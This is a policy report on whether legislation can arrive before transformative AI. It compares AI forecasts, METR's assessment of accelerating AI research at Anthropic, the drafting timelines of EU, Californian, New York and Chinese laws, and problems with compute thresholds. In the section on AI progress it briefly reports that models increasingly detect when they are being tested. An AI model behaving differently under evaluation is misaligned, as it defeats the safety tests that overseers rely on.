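# Whether regulation can work when transformative AI is expected within a few years

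## What does it mean to expect transformative AI within a few years?

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) by setting rules for how companies build, test, sell and use AI systems. Writing such rules usually takes years, and putting them into practice takes longer. Many AI researchers, and the heads of several of the largest AI companies, expect AI to transform society in less time than that. If they are right, a law that a parliament starts drafting today may take effect after the changes it was meant to address. Legislators could rush a law through because of this forecast, but if the forecast is wrong, the law may restrict the wrong activities for a long time.

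People who seem to disagree about when transformative AI will arrive are often talking about different things. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) defines transformative AI as AI that sets off a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability rather than effects on society. It usually means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, though nearly every forecaster defines it slightly differently. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at almost all such work. A person with "short timelines" expects AGI or transformative AI within about five years.

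Much of the case for short timelines rests on what happens inside frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. In late 2026 these are chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AI systems already do part of the research that produces more capable AI systems. If each generation does a larger part than the last, progress becomes self-reinforcing, a cycle called recursive self-improvement. The most visible sign of this cycle is code output, though it is a poor measure of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in the code each engineer produced per day by the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

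### What the companies forecast

On 25 November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg uses the term for an AI that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, defines AGI more strictly, as AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and still expects it within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). OpenAI has published a target rather than a forecast. It announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

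In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It used the term to mean systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, knew of no other AI company with an official date for such systems.

Some forecasters outside the companies give far later dates. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), compares several forecasts. The latest date comes from LEAP, a panel of experts and practised forecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys. In April and May 2026, its median forecast for AGI was 2050. The survey set a high bar for AGI, which had to beat experts in the top tenth of their field on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a human. Different definitions therefore explain some of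 the gap between 2028 and 2050, though it is hard to believe that they explain all of it.

Track records favour the companies somewhat. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever a leader promises in six months arrives in six to eighteen months. Applied to Hassabis's estimate of two to three years, this gives a range of two to nine years. Two years would be an emergency for legislators, while nine would let them work on an ordinary schedule. However, the rule comes from short-range predictions, and nobody has yet been able to grade a forecast of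 AGI itself.

### The evidence from inside Anthropic

Many forecasts moved in November 2026, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and it took no payment for the assessment. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, AI use and training compute (the computing power used to make a model).

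METR measured Anthropic's progress using the company's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That number is uncertain, because other ways of analysing the same scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR said this may be because the index understates Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Its overall judgement was a doubling, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

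METR was even more tentative about the causes. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but that other factors probably mattered more when the pace first picked up in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up over the next year (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

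Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed this evidence on the ground that the details could help other developers move faster. The public evidence is mostly the index, which covers tasks with clear right answers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration shows up once unreleased models are included, so a regulator watching the products on sale could easily have missed it.

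A doubling also implies more than it seems to. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure to how much faster the researchers themselves must be going. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Capability, in this model, is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so the growth rates of the two add up. Suppose compute grows at rate $c$ and software used to improve at rate $s$. If compute growth stays the same, doubling the total pace requires software to improve at

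$$2(c+s) - c = 2s + c,$$

which is $2 + c/s$ times its old rate. With $c$ somewhere between half of $s$ and all of it, that comes to 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up AI caused.

Software progress needs researchers and computing power for their experiments. If both count equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. The easy ideas also run out sooner at the higher pace, which leads Cotra to guess that researchers are currently sped up around tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold. The agreement is suggestive, but the estimate is sensitive to the assumption of equal weighting. If progress grew with the cube root of labour, the same speed-up would take 8 to 27 times the labour.

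None of this shows that current models are dangerous. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold by then.

### How the forecasts moved

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, revises the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. The forecasters all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" at some point in 2027, provided nobody substantially and deliberately slows development. The term means, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it with no human researchers than employ the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35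 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave only even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

They inferred from METR's figures that AI alone has sped up progress 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. A surprise that large could be a reason to shorten the forecast or to distrust the model behind it, and they spend part of the update looking for where the model went wrong. Their methods give arrival dates for the superhuman researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028.

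The AI safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic also moved to earlier dates. In February 2026, a note on Jurkovic's post *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* put AGI at the end of 2029. A later note on the same post, dated 17 November, gives a median of around the end of 2027. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) puts the median date for superintelligence at "perhaps" early 2028 if nobody intervenes to slow things down, and urges that somebody do so.

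These revisions are less independent than they look, because Lifland and colleagues and Jurkovic both give the METR assessment as their main reason. If the redacted evidence misled METR, both would move their dates later again. Forecasts also moved in the other direction recently. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. By November the same group judged the AI-driven speed-up to be five months ahead of the scenario. The two comparisons use different measures, so they don't strictly conflict, but anyone who had timed a bill to the forecast would have had to reschedule it twice in a year.

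Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), object instead to the idea that capability sets the pace of AI's effects. They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. But they argue that people and organisations have to change how they work before the effects arrive. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. METR's index measures performance on checkable tasks, so its doubling is compatible with their scepticism.

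Nobody knows how long organisations would take to change. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a naive estimate of ten years for AI, based on the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being present in them. It also argues that the gap could be shorter. Firms adopted computers slowly because they had to hire specialists to run them, but an AGI could do that work itself.

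For lawmakers, this means there are at least two timelines, and both could be right. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, lawmakers may have a decade to develop rules about how hospitals or banks use AI. They may have only a year or two to develop rules about what frontier developers do with their own research models, if Lifland and colleagues are right.

### The tools, and why they lag

The strongest tool a government has is a statute, a law that the legislature passes and the courts enforce. California and New York have statutes that require frontier developers to publish their policies for dealing with catastrophic risks. Statutes are hard to pass and hard to amend, so legislatures often leave the details to agencies, which write rules under the statute's authority. Similarly, the European Commission can use delegated acts to change non-essential parts of an EU law without repeating the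 whole legislative procedure.

A president can sign an executive order in an afternoon, but it mostly directs the government's own departments, and the next president can cancel it just as fast. In January 2025, Donald Trump cancelled the order on AI that Joe Biden had signed in October 2023.

Liability lets courts make a company pay for harm it has caused. It often needs no new law, but it usually applies only after someone has been hurt. Technical standards are written methods for testing or documenting a product. Expert bodies draft them, and companies may ignore them until a law or contract makes them compulsory.

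The weakest tool on paper is the voluntary pledge, which a company can change after making it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, one such pledge, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. The company will treat the threshold as met when its models improve at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

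Technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it, which the legal scholar Gary Marchant named the "pacing problem" in 2011. Tekla Emborg's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) illustrates it with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 proposal dealt with AI systems built for specific purposes and had no definition of general-purpose AI. Then ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and in the last weeks of 2023 negotiators were fighting over how to fit such models into the text. Emborg sees two remedies, speeding up the law or slowing down the technology, and thinks the second is dismissed too quickly. Some writers call the second remedy "pacing" the frontier, but "slowing the frontier" is clearer because it is harder to confuse with Marchant's term.

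Faster law would not be enough because of the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society could still change its course easily but doesn't yet know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are plain, people and industries depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Winter and Bullock give a small example of acting too soon, the Audio Home Recording Act. The US Congress passed it in 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost at once. They also observe that regulatory regimes are hard to change once in place, so the dilemma applies to the law as well as to the technology.

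Collingridge was thinking of technologies that took decades to become established. If transformative AI arrives within a few years, the period when regulators understand it well enough to act and can still change its course might last a few months, or not exist at all.

The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025, calls a related difficulty the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act on thin evidence may impose useless or unnecessary measures, but if they wait for strong evidence, the danger may arrive first. Collingridge was concerned with how hard it becomes to change course, whereas the evidence dilemma concerns how much proof to require before trying. The METR assessment is an awkward case because there is better evidence than governments usually get, but most of it is confidential.

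### Three separate questions

People who argue that regulation cannot work on short timelines often conflate several claims. One is that a legislature or agency cannot finish a rule and bring it into force before the developments it concerns. Whether that is true depends on the forecast and on the regulatory tool, since an executive order and a statute take very different amounts of time.

A rule can also miss the systems or events that matter most, even if it is passed quickly. If the EU had adopted the Commission's 2021 proposal within a month, the law would have been in force in time but would not have defined the systems that soon mattered most. A rule that applies only when a company releases a model to the public has a similar gap if the important events happen during internal use, meaning a developer's use of its own models within the company.

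Last, even a well-timed and well-aimed rule needs companies that comply with it, or an authority that can detect violations and enforce the rule. If a law required a developer to stop and report once AI had doubled the pace of its research, for example, someone would have to measure that pace. METR produced a rough estimate in eleven weeks because Anthropic invited it in, and Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public would see.

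## How long does it take to make a law, and how does that compare with AI progress?

A good measure of how fast a government can act on AI is the time from a law's first formal proposal to the first day a company could break it. The signing date is a poor guide because a bill may spend years in a legislature before it is signed, and most AI laws then give companies months or years to prepare. For the AI laws below, the time from proposal to that first day has ranged from four months to nearly four years, and some parts of the EU's AI Act will take more than seven.

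| Law | Clock starts | Signed or published | First applies | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: banned practices | 21 April 2021 | 12 July 2024 | 2 February 2025 | 45 |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | 21 April 2021 | 12 July 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 51 |
| EU AI Act: stand-alone high-risk systems | 21 April 2021 | 12 July 2024 | 2 December 2027 | 79 |
| California, counted from SB 1047 | 7 February 2024 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 23 |
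| California, SB 53 alone | 7 January 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 12 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 5 March 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 22 |
| China's generative AI measures | 11 April 2023 | 13 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 4 |
| USA PATRIOT Act | 11 September 2001 (the attacks) | 26 October 2001 | 26 October 2001 | 1.5 |
| US bank rescue | 20 September 2008 | 3 October 2008 | 3 October 2008 | 0.4 |

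The table includes only laws that passed. It has no row for a US federal law on frontier developers, for example, because Congress has not passed one. Since many bills never pass, the durations in the table understate how long a new bill is likely to take.

### Where the time went

The EU took 39 months to agree on the text of its AI Act and then brought it into force in stages. Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring, applied from February 2025, but the chapter on penalties took effect only in August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing updated in October 2026. The date of the first enforceable duty therefore depends on whether a ban without penalties counts. Fines for providers of general-purpose models did not apply until August 2026, more than five years after the Act was proposed.

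The longest delays came after legislators had passed the Act. Companies that build "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, can show that they comply with the Act by following harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The Commission requested these standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. The standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. As of that October, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models.

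Partly for this reason, the EU postponed the high-risk rules in a second law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Stand-alone systems now have until December 2027 instead of August 2026, and AI built into regulated products has until August 2028. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, and the EU published the text on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline (Garrigues, *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*). Until those last few weeks, a careful company had to keep preparing for the old deadline, even though it was widely expected to move. Raposo (2026), a critic who thinks the Act overregulates, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU only gained time.

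However, the Omnibus is also evidence that the EU can act quickly. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it entered into force eight months later, on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case. It also added a ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The European Commission's *AI Act* page dates the ban to December 2026, about a year after the Omnibus was proposed. This narrow addition to an existing law therefore took about a quarter of the time that the original bans had taken. However, this is only one case, and few politicians would want to be seen opposing such a ban.

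The time California took depends on which bill you start counting from. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models, in February 2024. It passed the state Senate by 32 votes to 1 in May, and Wiener amended it heavily in August on industry advice (Bustamante, 2024, *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*). Both chambers then approved it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom instead convened a working group to draw up a policy framework for frontier models, according to a legislative analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (*SB 53*, 2025). Wiener's next bill, SB 53, adopted key elements of the group's report.

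Plural Policy's bill tracker, *SB 53*, shows that the new bill became law less than nine months after it was introduced. Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing its predecessor, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Twelve months is the right figure for how fast California's legislature can act once the arguments are over. Twenty-three months is a better figure for a planner who has an idea but no agreement yet, and even that produced a weaker law than the one Wiener first proposed.

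New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act took about nine months to go from introduction to signing, and it takes effect about a year after that. Legislators introduced it in March 2025, according to Kris Yotam's wiki entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. They passed it in June, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul signed on condition that the law be amended. The amendments followed in March 2026 and brought it close to California's. They also set the start date at 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

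California gave companies three months after the signing, while New York gave them just over a year for a similar law. But New York had to set up a regulator. Its AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, according to Spangler's (2026) *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. On 17 November, six weeks before the law was due to start, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. If the law had started earlier, the state would have had almost nobody to enforce it.

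China's measures on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, took effect four months after they were proposed. The country's internet regulator published a draft in April 2023, took comments for a month, and issued a final version in July that applied from 15 August. The final version was narrower than the draft because it excluded systems that companies do not offer to the public. The regulator could move this quickly because it was writing rules under existing statutes, so no legislature had to vote. Four months is therefore a fair benchmark for an agency that already has the power to act, but not for a parliament that has to pass a new law.

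### Laws passed in a crisis

Democracies can also legislate within weeks. George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. On 20 September 2008, the Treasury sent Congress a three-page plan to rescue the banks. The House of Representatives rejected a longer version nine days later, share prices plunged, and Congress passed a revised bill that Bush signed on 3 October.

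Both laws had advantages that an AI bill might lack. The Justice Department had wanted several of the PATRIOT Act's powers for years, so much of the thinking was done before the attacks. The bank rescue mostly gave the Treasury money and discretion. Within two weeks of the signing, the Treasury announced that it would buy shares in banks, although it had presented the plan to Congress as a way to buy bad mortgage assets. Congress can pass such a law quickly because the law leaves the hard decisions to somebody else. To pass a law that specifies exactly what frontier developers must test and report, Congress would have to make those decisions first.

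Some legislators are counting on a crisis. In September 2026, Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, told reporters that the Senate should return to Washington if a "catastrophic event" involving AI happened before the November election, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Waiting for one might work well if the first disaster is small. But both emergency laws came after the damage had begun, and society might not recover from some of the harms that worry people with short timelines. A crisis could also be confidential, like much of METR's evidence about Anthropic, and then voters would have nothing to react to.

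### Rules that agencies write

In the United States, a statute often leaves the details to an agency, which must draft a rule, take public comments, answer them and prepare for lawsuits. In *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, traced 16 rules and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly fourteen. If Congress passed an AI statute in 2027 and the agency took the average time, the detailed rules would arrive in 2031.

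The sixteen rules were hand-picked, so they may not be typical, and scholars dispute whether rulemaking is generally this slow. Many administrative lawyers believe in "ossification", the idea that courts, presidents and Congress have imposed so many procedural requirements that agencies can hardly make rules any more. In *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined this using Department of the Interior records from 1950 to 1990. They found mixed and fairly weak evidence of a serious or widespread problem, because the department kept issuing many rules, usually quickly.

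Richard Pierce, a professor of administrative law, replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012) that most of those rules were minor. Nobody sues over a routine adjustment to a hunting season, so issuing hundreds of them doesn't show that a department could finish a large, contested rule. Pierce's objection seems decisive for AI, because a federal rule on frontier models would affect some of the most valuable companies in the world and would look much more like GAO's cases than like the Interior Department's typical rule. Still, four years is an average, and GAO's fastest rule took only about a year.

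### What stops a bill

A governor's veto is the simplest obstacle. California Governor Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) begins by noting that the state is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A governor in that position has a lot to lose from a law that drives companies away, but also has unusual power over them. In New York, Governor Hochul signed the RAISE bill only after legislators had agreed to change it. A memorandum accompanying her signature criticized the bill for imposing broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Governors therefore affect a law's content as well as its timing, and sponsors may weaken a bill in advance to avoid losing a year to a veto.

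Federal law can also override state laws, which is called preemption. In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ban on state AI regulation into a large budget bill. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tried to save the ban with a compromise, but Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee backed out of the deal, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, according to Public Citizen, a campaign group that had opposed it.

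That December, President Trump instead issued an executive order directing the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws it considered too burdensome. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act eight days later (Skadden, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, 2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the prospect of a lawsuit makes it harder for companies to know which duties will last.

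Preemption could slow regulation, because the states have so far legislated faster than Congress. Little would be lost if Congress passed strong rules of its own on the same day it overrode state laws. But if it overrode them first and left its own rules for later, the United States would give up laws that took 12 to 23 months to make and wait for a federal law with no set date. Supporters of preemption answer that companies cannot sensibly follow dozens of different state laws, and that the confusion helps China. That is a reasonable case for one national standard, but a much weaker one for overriding state laws before the standard exists.

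By September 2026, Senate negotiators had a draft bill that joined the two. It would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two weeks later, talks between the parties had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could introduce a joint bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Some House Democrats were asking Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*).

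On 29 September, the day Everett and Gold's report appeared, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a separate bill by unanimous consent. This procedure skips committees, debate and a recorded vote, but a single objection stops it. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Warner said the bill was as pared down as possible, but Cruz objected.

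According to Roll Call, Cruz objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the department, where he would prefer a role for "independent judges", and that it did nothing about the patchwork of state laws. He also argued that Congress should not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner". He said he shared the concerns about safety, and he was working on a catastrophic risk bill with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

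The people who control the federal government did not want this law, or did not want it yet, and faster procedures would not have changed that. Cruz's objection alone did not stop federal AI regulation that day. Warner was asking to skip every ordinary step for a bill that did not yet have a number, and even without the objection, the bill would still have needed the House and the president. Asked why tech leaders should be trusted to regulate themselves, Trump answered that they were "outstanding people". Johnson, after lunch at the White House with Trump and the heads of several AI companies, promised to "keep steady hands at the wheel" and committed to no legislation.

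### How far AI moved in the meantime

The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, when New York's legislators were about to introduce the RAISE Act. When the report came out, the law was still eleven months from taking effect.

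SB 53 was introduced and took effect over nearly the same year. In that time, AI systems also reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Models more often detected when they were being tested, which made safety tests before release less reliable. This hardly affects a duty to publish a safety policy, but it is a problem for a law that depends on such tests.

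As a rough illustration, suppose that the length of coding task AI can handle triples every year. It grew at least that fast between those two points. Over $L$ months, it grows by a factor of $3^{L/12}$. That is about 1.4 over the four months China took, 3 over the 12 months for SB 53, 7.5 over the 22 months for RAISE, and 60 over the 45 months between the EU's proposal and its first bans. Extrapolating back at the same rate gives a task length of about ten seconds in April 2021, which seems plausible for the language models of that time.

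This arithmetic assumes a steady pace, but the pace has recently varied. The half-hour figure is already out of date, and METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed since October 2025 suggests that AI changed more in the later part of RAISE's waiting period than in the earlier part. But METR used a different scale, so its number cannot be put directly into the formula. Coding is also one of the areas where AI improves fastest. Bengio and colleagues call performance "jagged" because the same systems still failed at some seemingly simple tasks.

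A law can remain useful even after a sixtyfold increase in AI capability. Software that sorts job applications was on the EU's list of high-risk uses in 2021, and regulating it will still make sense in December 2027. The parts of a law that describe the technology itself go out of date fastest. The EU's negotiators also had time to add the chapter on general-purpose models, which the original proposal lacked.

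### What European experts expected

Few people have systematically asked policy experts whether governments can keep up. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) did so in *Governing rapid technological change*, using a Policy Delphi, a multi-round survey that aims to bring out both disagreement and consensus among experts. In April 2024 they invited 203 specialists in European AI policy. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second. In total, 29 different people took part, mostly academics, policymakers and staff of think tanks and campaign groups.

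In the first round, 81% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, leaving gaps in regulation. The rest were neutral. 86% called this outcome undesirable. Respondents were much more divided on whether the AI Act's approach of sorting uses by risk would hold up as general-purpose systems improved. A third thought it would, a quarter thought it wouldn't, and the largest group was neutral.

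The headline figure is weaker than it sounds. It comes from 18 people, about one in eleven of those invited, and people who worry about regulatory gaps may have been more likely to reply. Only two of the first-round respondents worked in industry. The question covered a ten-year period, so the answers don't show what the experts would have said about a two-year one. Since the survey ran in mid-2024, none of them knew about the acceleration described in the previous section.

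The comments are more useful than the percentages. One expert pointed out that the AI Act took years to draft and that many people still thought it rushed and premature. Another called the claim that regulation necessarily lags behind innovation old and "not universally true", and wrote that the purpose of regulation is to set out the values that new technologies must meet, not to follow technology. This argument is a good defence of general duties, such as a duty not to discriminate. It works less well for rules on frontier developers, where the dispute is about which tests to run on which models, and by when.

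In the second round, 84% of respondents said that to keep the AI Act up to date, it was important for the enforcing authorities to have enough resources. Only 61% said the same of a technology-neutral definition of AI (one not tied to a particular technique), although such definitions are a standard European way to keep laws from becoming outdated. The EU's missing standards and New York's late hiring are consistent with the emphasis on resources, because in both places the legislature had acted and the remaining work needed staff and expertise.

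### The odds of arriving in time

A simple model shows how much a delay costs under different forecasts. It is an illustration, not a prediction. Suppose transformative AI has the same chance of arriving in every month that it hasn't yet arrived, which statisticians call an exponential distribution. If the median arrival time is $m$ months from now, the chance that it is still to come halves every $m$ months. A rule that takes $L$ months is then in force first with probability

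$$P = 2^{-L/m}.$$

| Median arrival | L = 6 months | L = 12 | L = 24 | L = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 15 months | 76% | 57% | 33% | 11% |
| m = 60 months | 93% | 87% | 76% | 57% |

A median of 15 months from December 2026 falls in March 2028, close to Jurkovic's date for superintelligence. A median of 60 months is the outer edge of what counts as short timelines. With the 15-month median, a new law that moved as fast as SB 53 would have a 57% chance of arriving before transformative AI. The chance would be 36% at the speed of the RAISE Act and about one in eight at the speed of the EU's first bans. Speed also matters more when time is short. Cutting the time a law takes from 24 months to 12 raises its chance by 24 percentage points if the median is 15 months, but by only 11 if it is 60.

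The exponential assumption probably makes slow laws look more likely to be in time than they are. It gives a 24% chance that transformative AI arrives in the first six months and an 11% chance that it takes more than four years, but most people who forecast a particular date think arrival is most likely near that date. Suppose instead that it were certain to arrive between months 10 and 20, with every month equally likely. The median would still be 15 months, but a rule that took six months to make would always be in time, one that took twelve months would be in time 80% of the time, and one that took 24 months would never be in time.

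The model also treats $L$ as known and the law as certain to pass. If a 24-month bill has an even chance of passing, its 33% falls to about 16%. The speed of lawmaking also depends partly on the speed of AI progress. Rapid progress could frighten a legislature into acting within weeks, as the financial crisis did to Congress in 2008, or make AI companies rich enough to lobby harder against the bill.

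The last simplification has the opposite effect. The model counts a rule as too late even if it arrives only a day after the AI does. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, that is too strict for rules on how hospitals or banks use AI, which could arrive later and still be in time.

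## Why might a law fail even if it arrives in time?

In the odds above, a rule counts as a success once it is in force. But a law can arrive on time and regulate the wrong thing, and some critics think AI laws will make the danger worse. Some of these critics want no new AI law, while others want far stricter laws than any legislature has passed.

### Rules aimed at the wrong thing

Legislators can rarely regulate directly what they care about, because it is too hard to measure. For example, they want people to drive safely, so they set a speed limit. The limit is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the law's purpose. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, calls a rule "misspecified" when its proxy stops serving that purpose. The rule may exclude cases it should cover, include cases it shouldn't, or both.

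A law on frontier AI needs a proxy for "dangerously capable", and legislators have usually chosen the resources used to train a model. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that this threshold would have been obsolete within a few months. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which was among the best reasoning models at the time. The final training run for the model it was built on apparently cost less than $6 million. California would have needed a new bill to change the threshold. Earlier drafts had used a definition that was easier to update, and legislators probably added the fixed sum to reassure start-ups that the bill would not apply to them.

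DeepSeek is stronger evidence against the bill's threshold than against the bill as a whole. The largest American developers were still spending heavily on training, so the bill would probably have covered whichever developer reached a dangerous ability first. It would have missed cheaper models that reached the same ability months later. Missing them is tolerable if the aim is to spot new dangers early, but not if it is to keep dangerous abilities from spreading.

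A rough calculation shows how fast such a line goes out of date. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* puts the growth in computing power per dollar at a doubling about every two years, which is a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ a year. Better algorithms also cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold each year, according to an Epoch AI estimate in the Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance*. If an ability costs $C_0$ to train today, then after $t$ years it costs

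$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{(3\sqrt{2})^{t}}.$$

An AI capability that costs $100 million to achieve today would cost about $24 million in a year and $5.6 million in two. A legal threshold set in computing power rather than dollars becomes both too broad and too narrow. More companies can afford to cross it as computing gets cheaper, including some whose models are unremarkable by then, while dangerous models fall below it because better algorithms need less computing power.

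Repeatedly updating a law's technical threshold may not keep the law effective, as US export controls on supercomputers showed. In 1991 the controls applied to any machine that could exceed 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon caught up, and the Clinton administration raised the limit six times, including three times in 2000, until it reached 85 billion. By then the limit hardly mattered, because engineers had learned in the late 1990s to link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. Anyone could build a machine that exceeded the limit by combining machines that didn't. The government kept using the measure until 2006.

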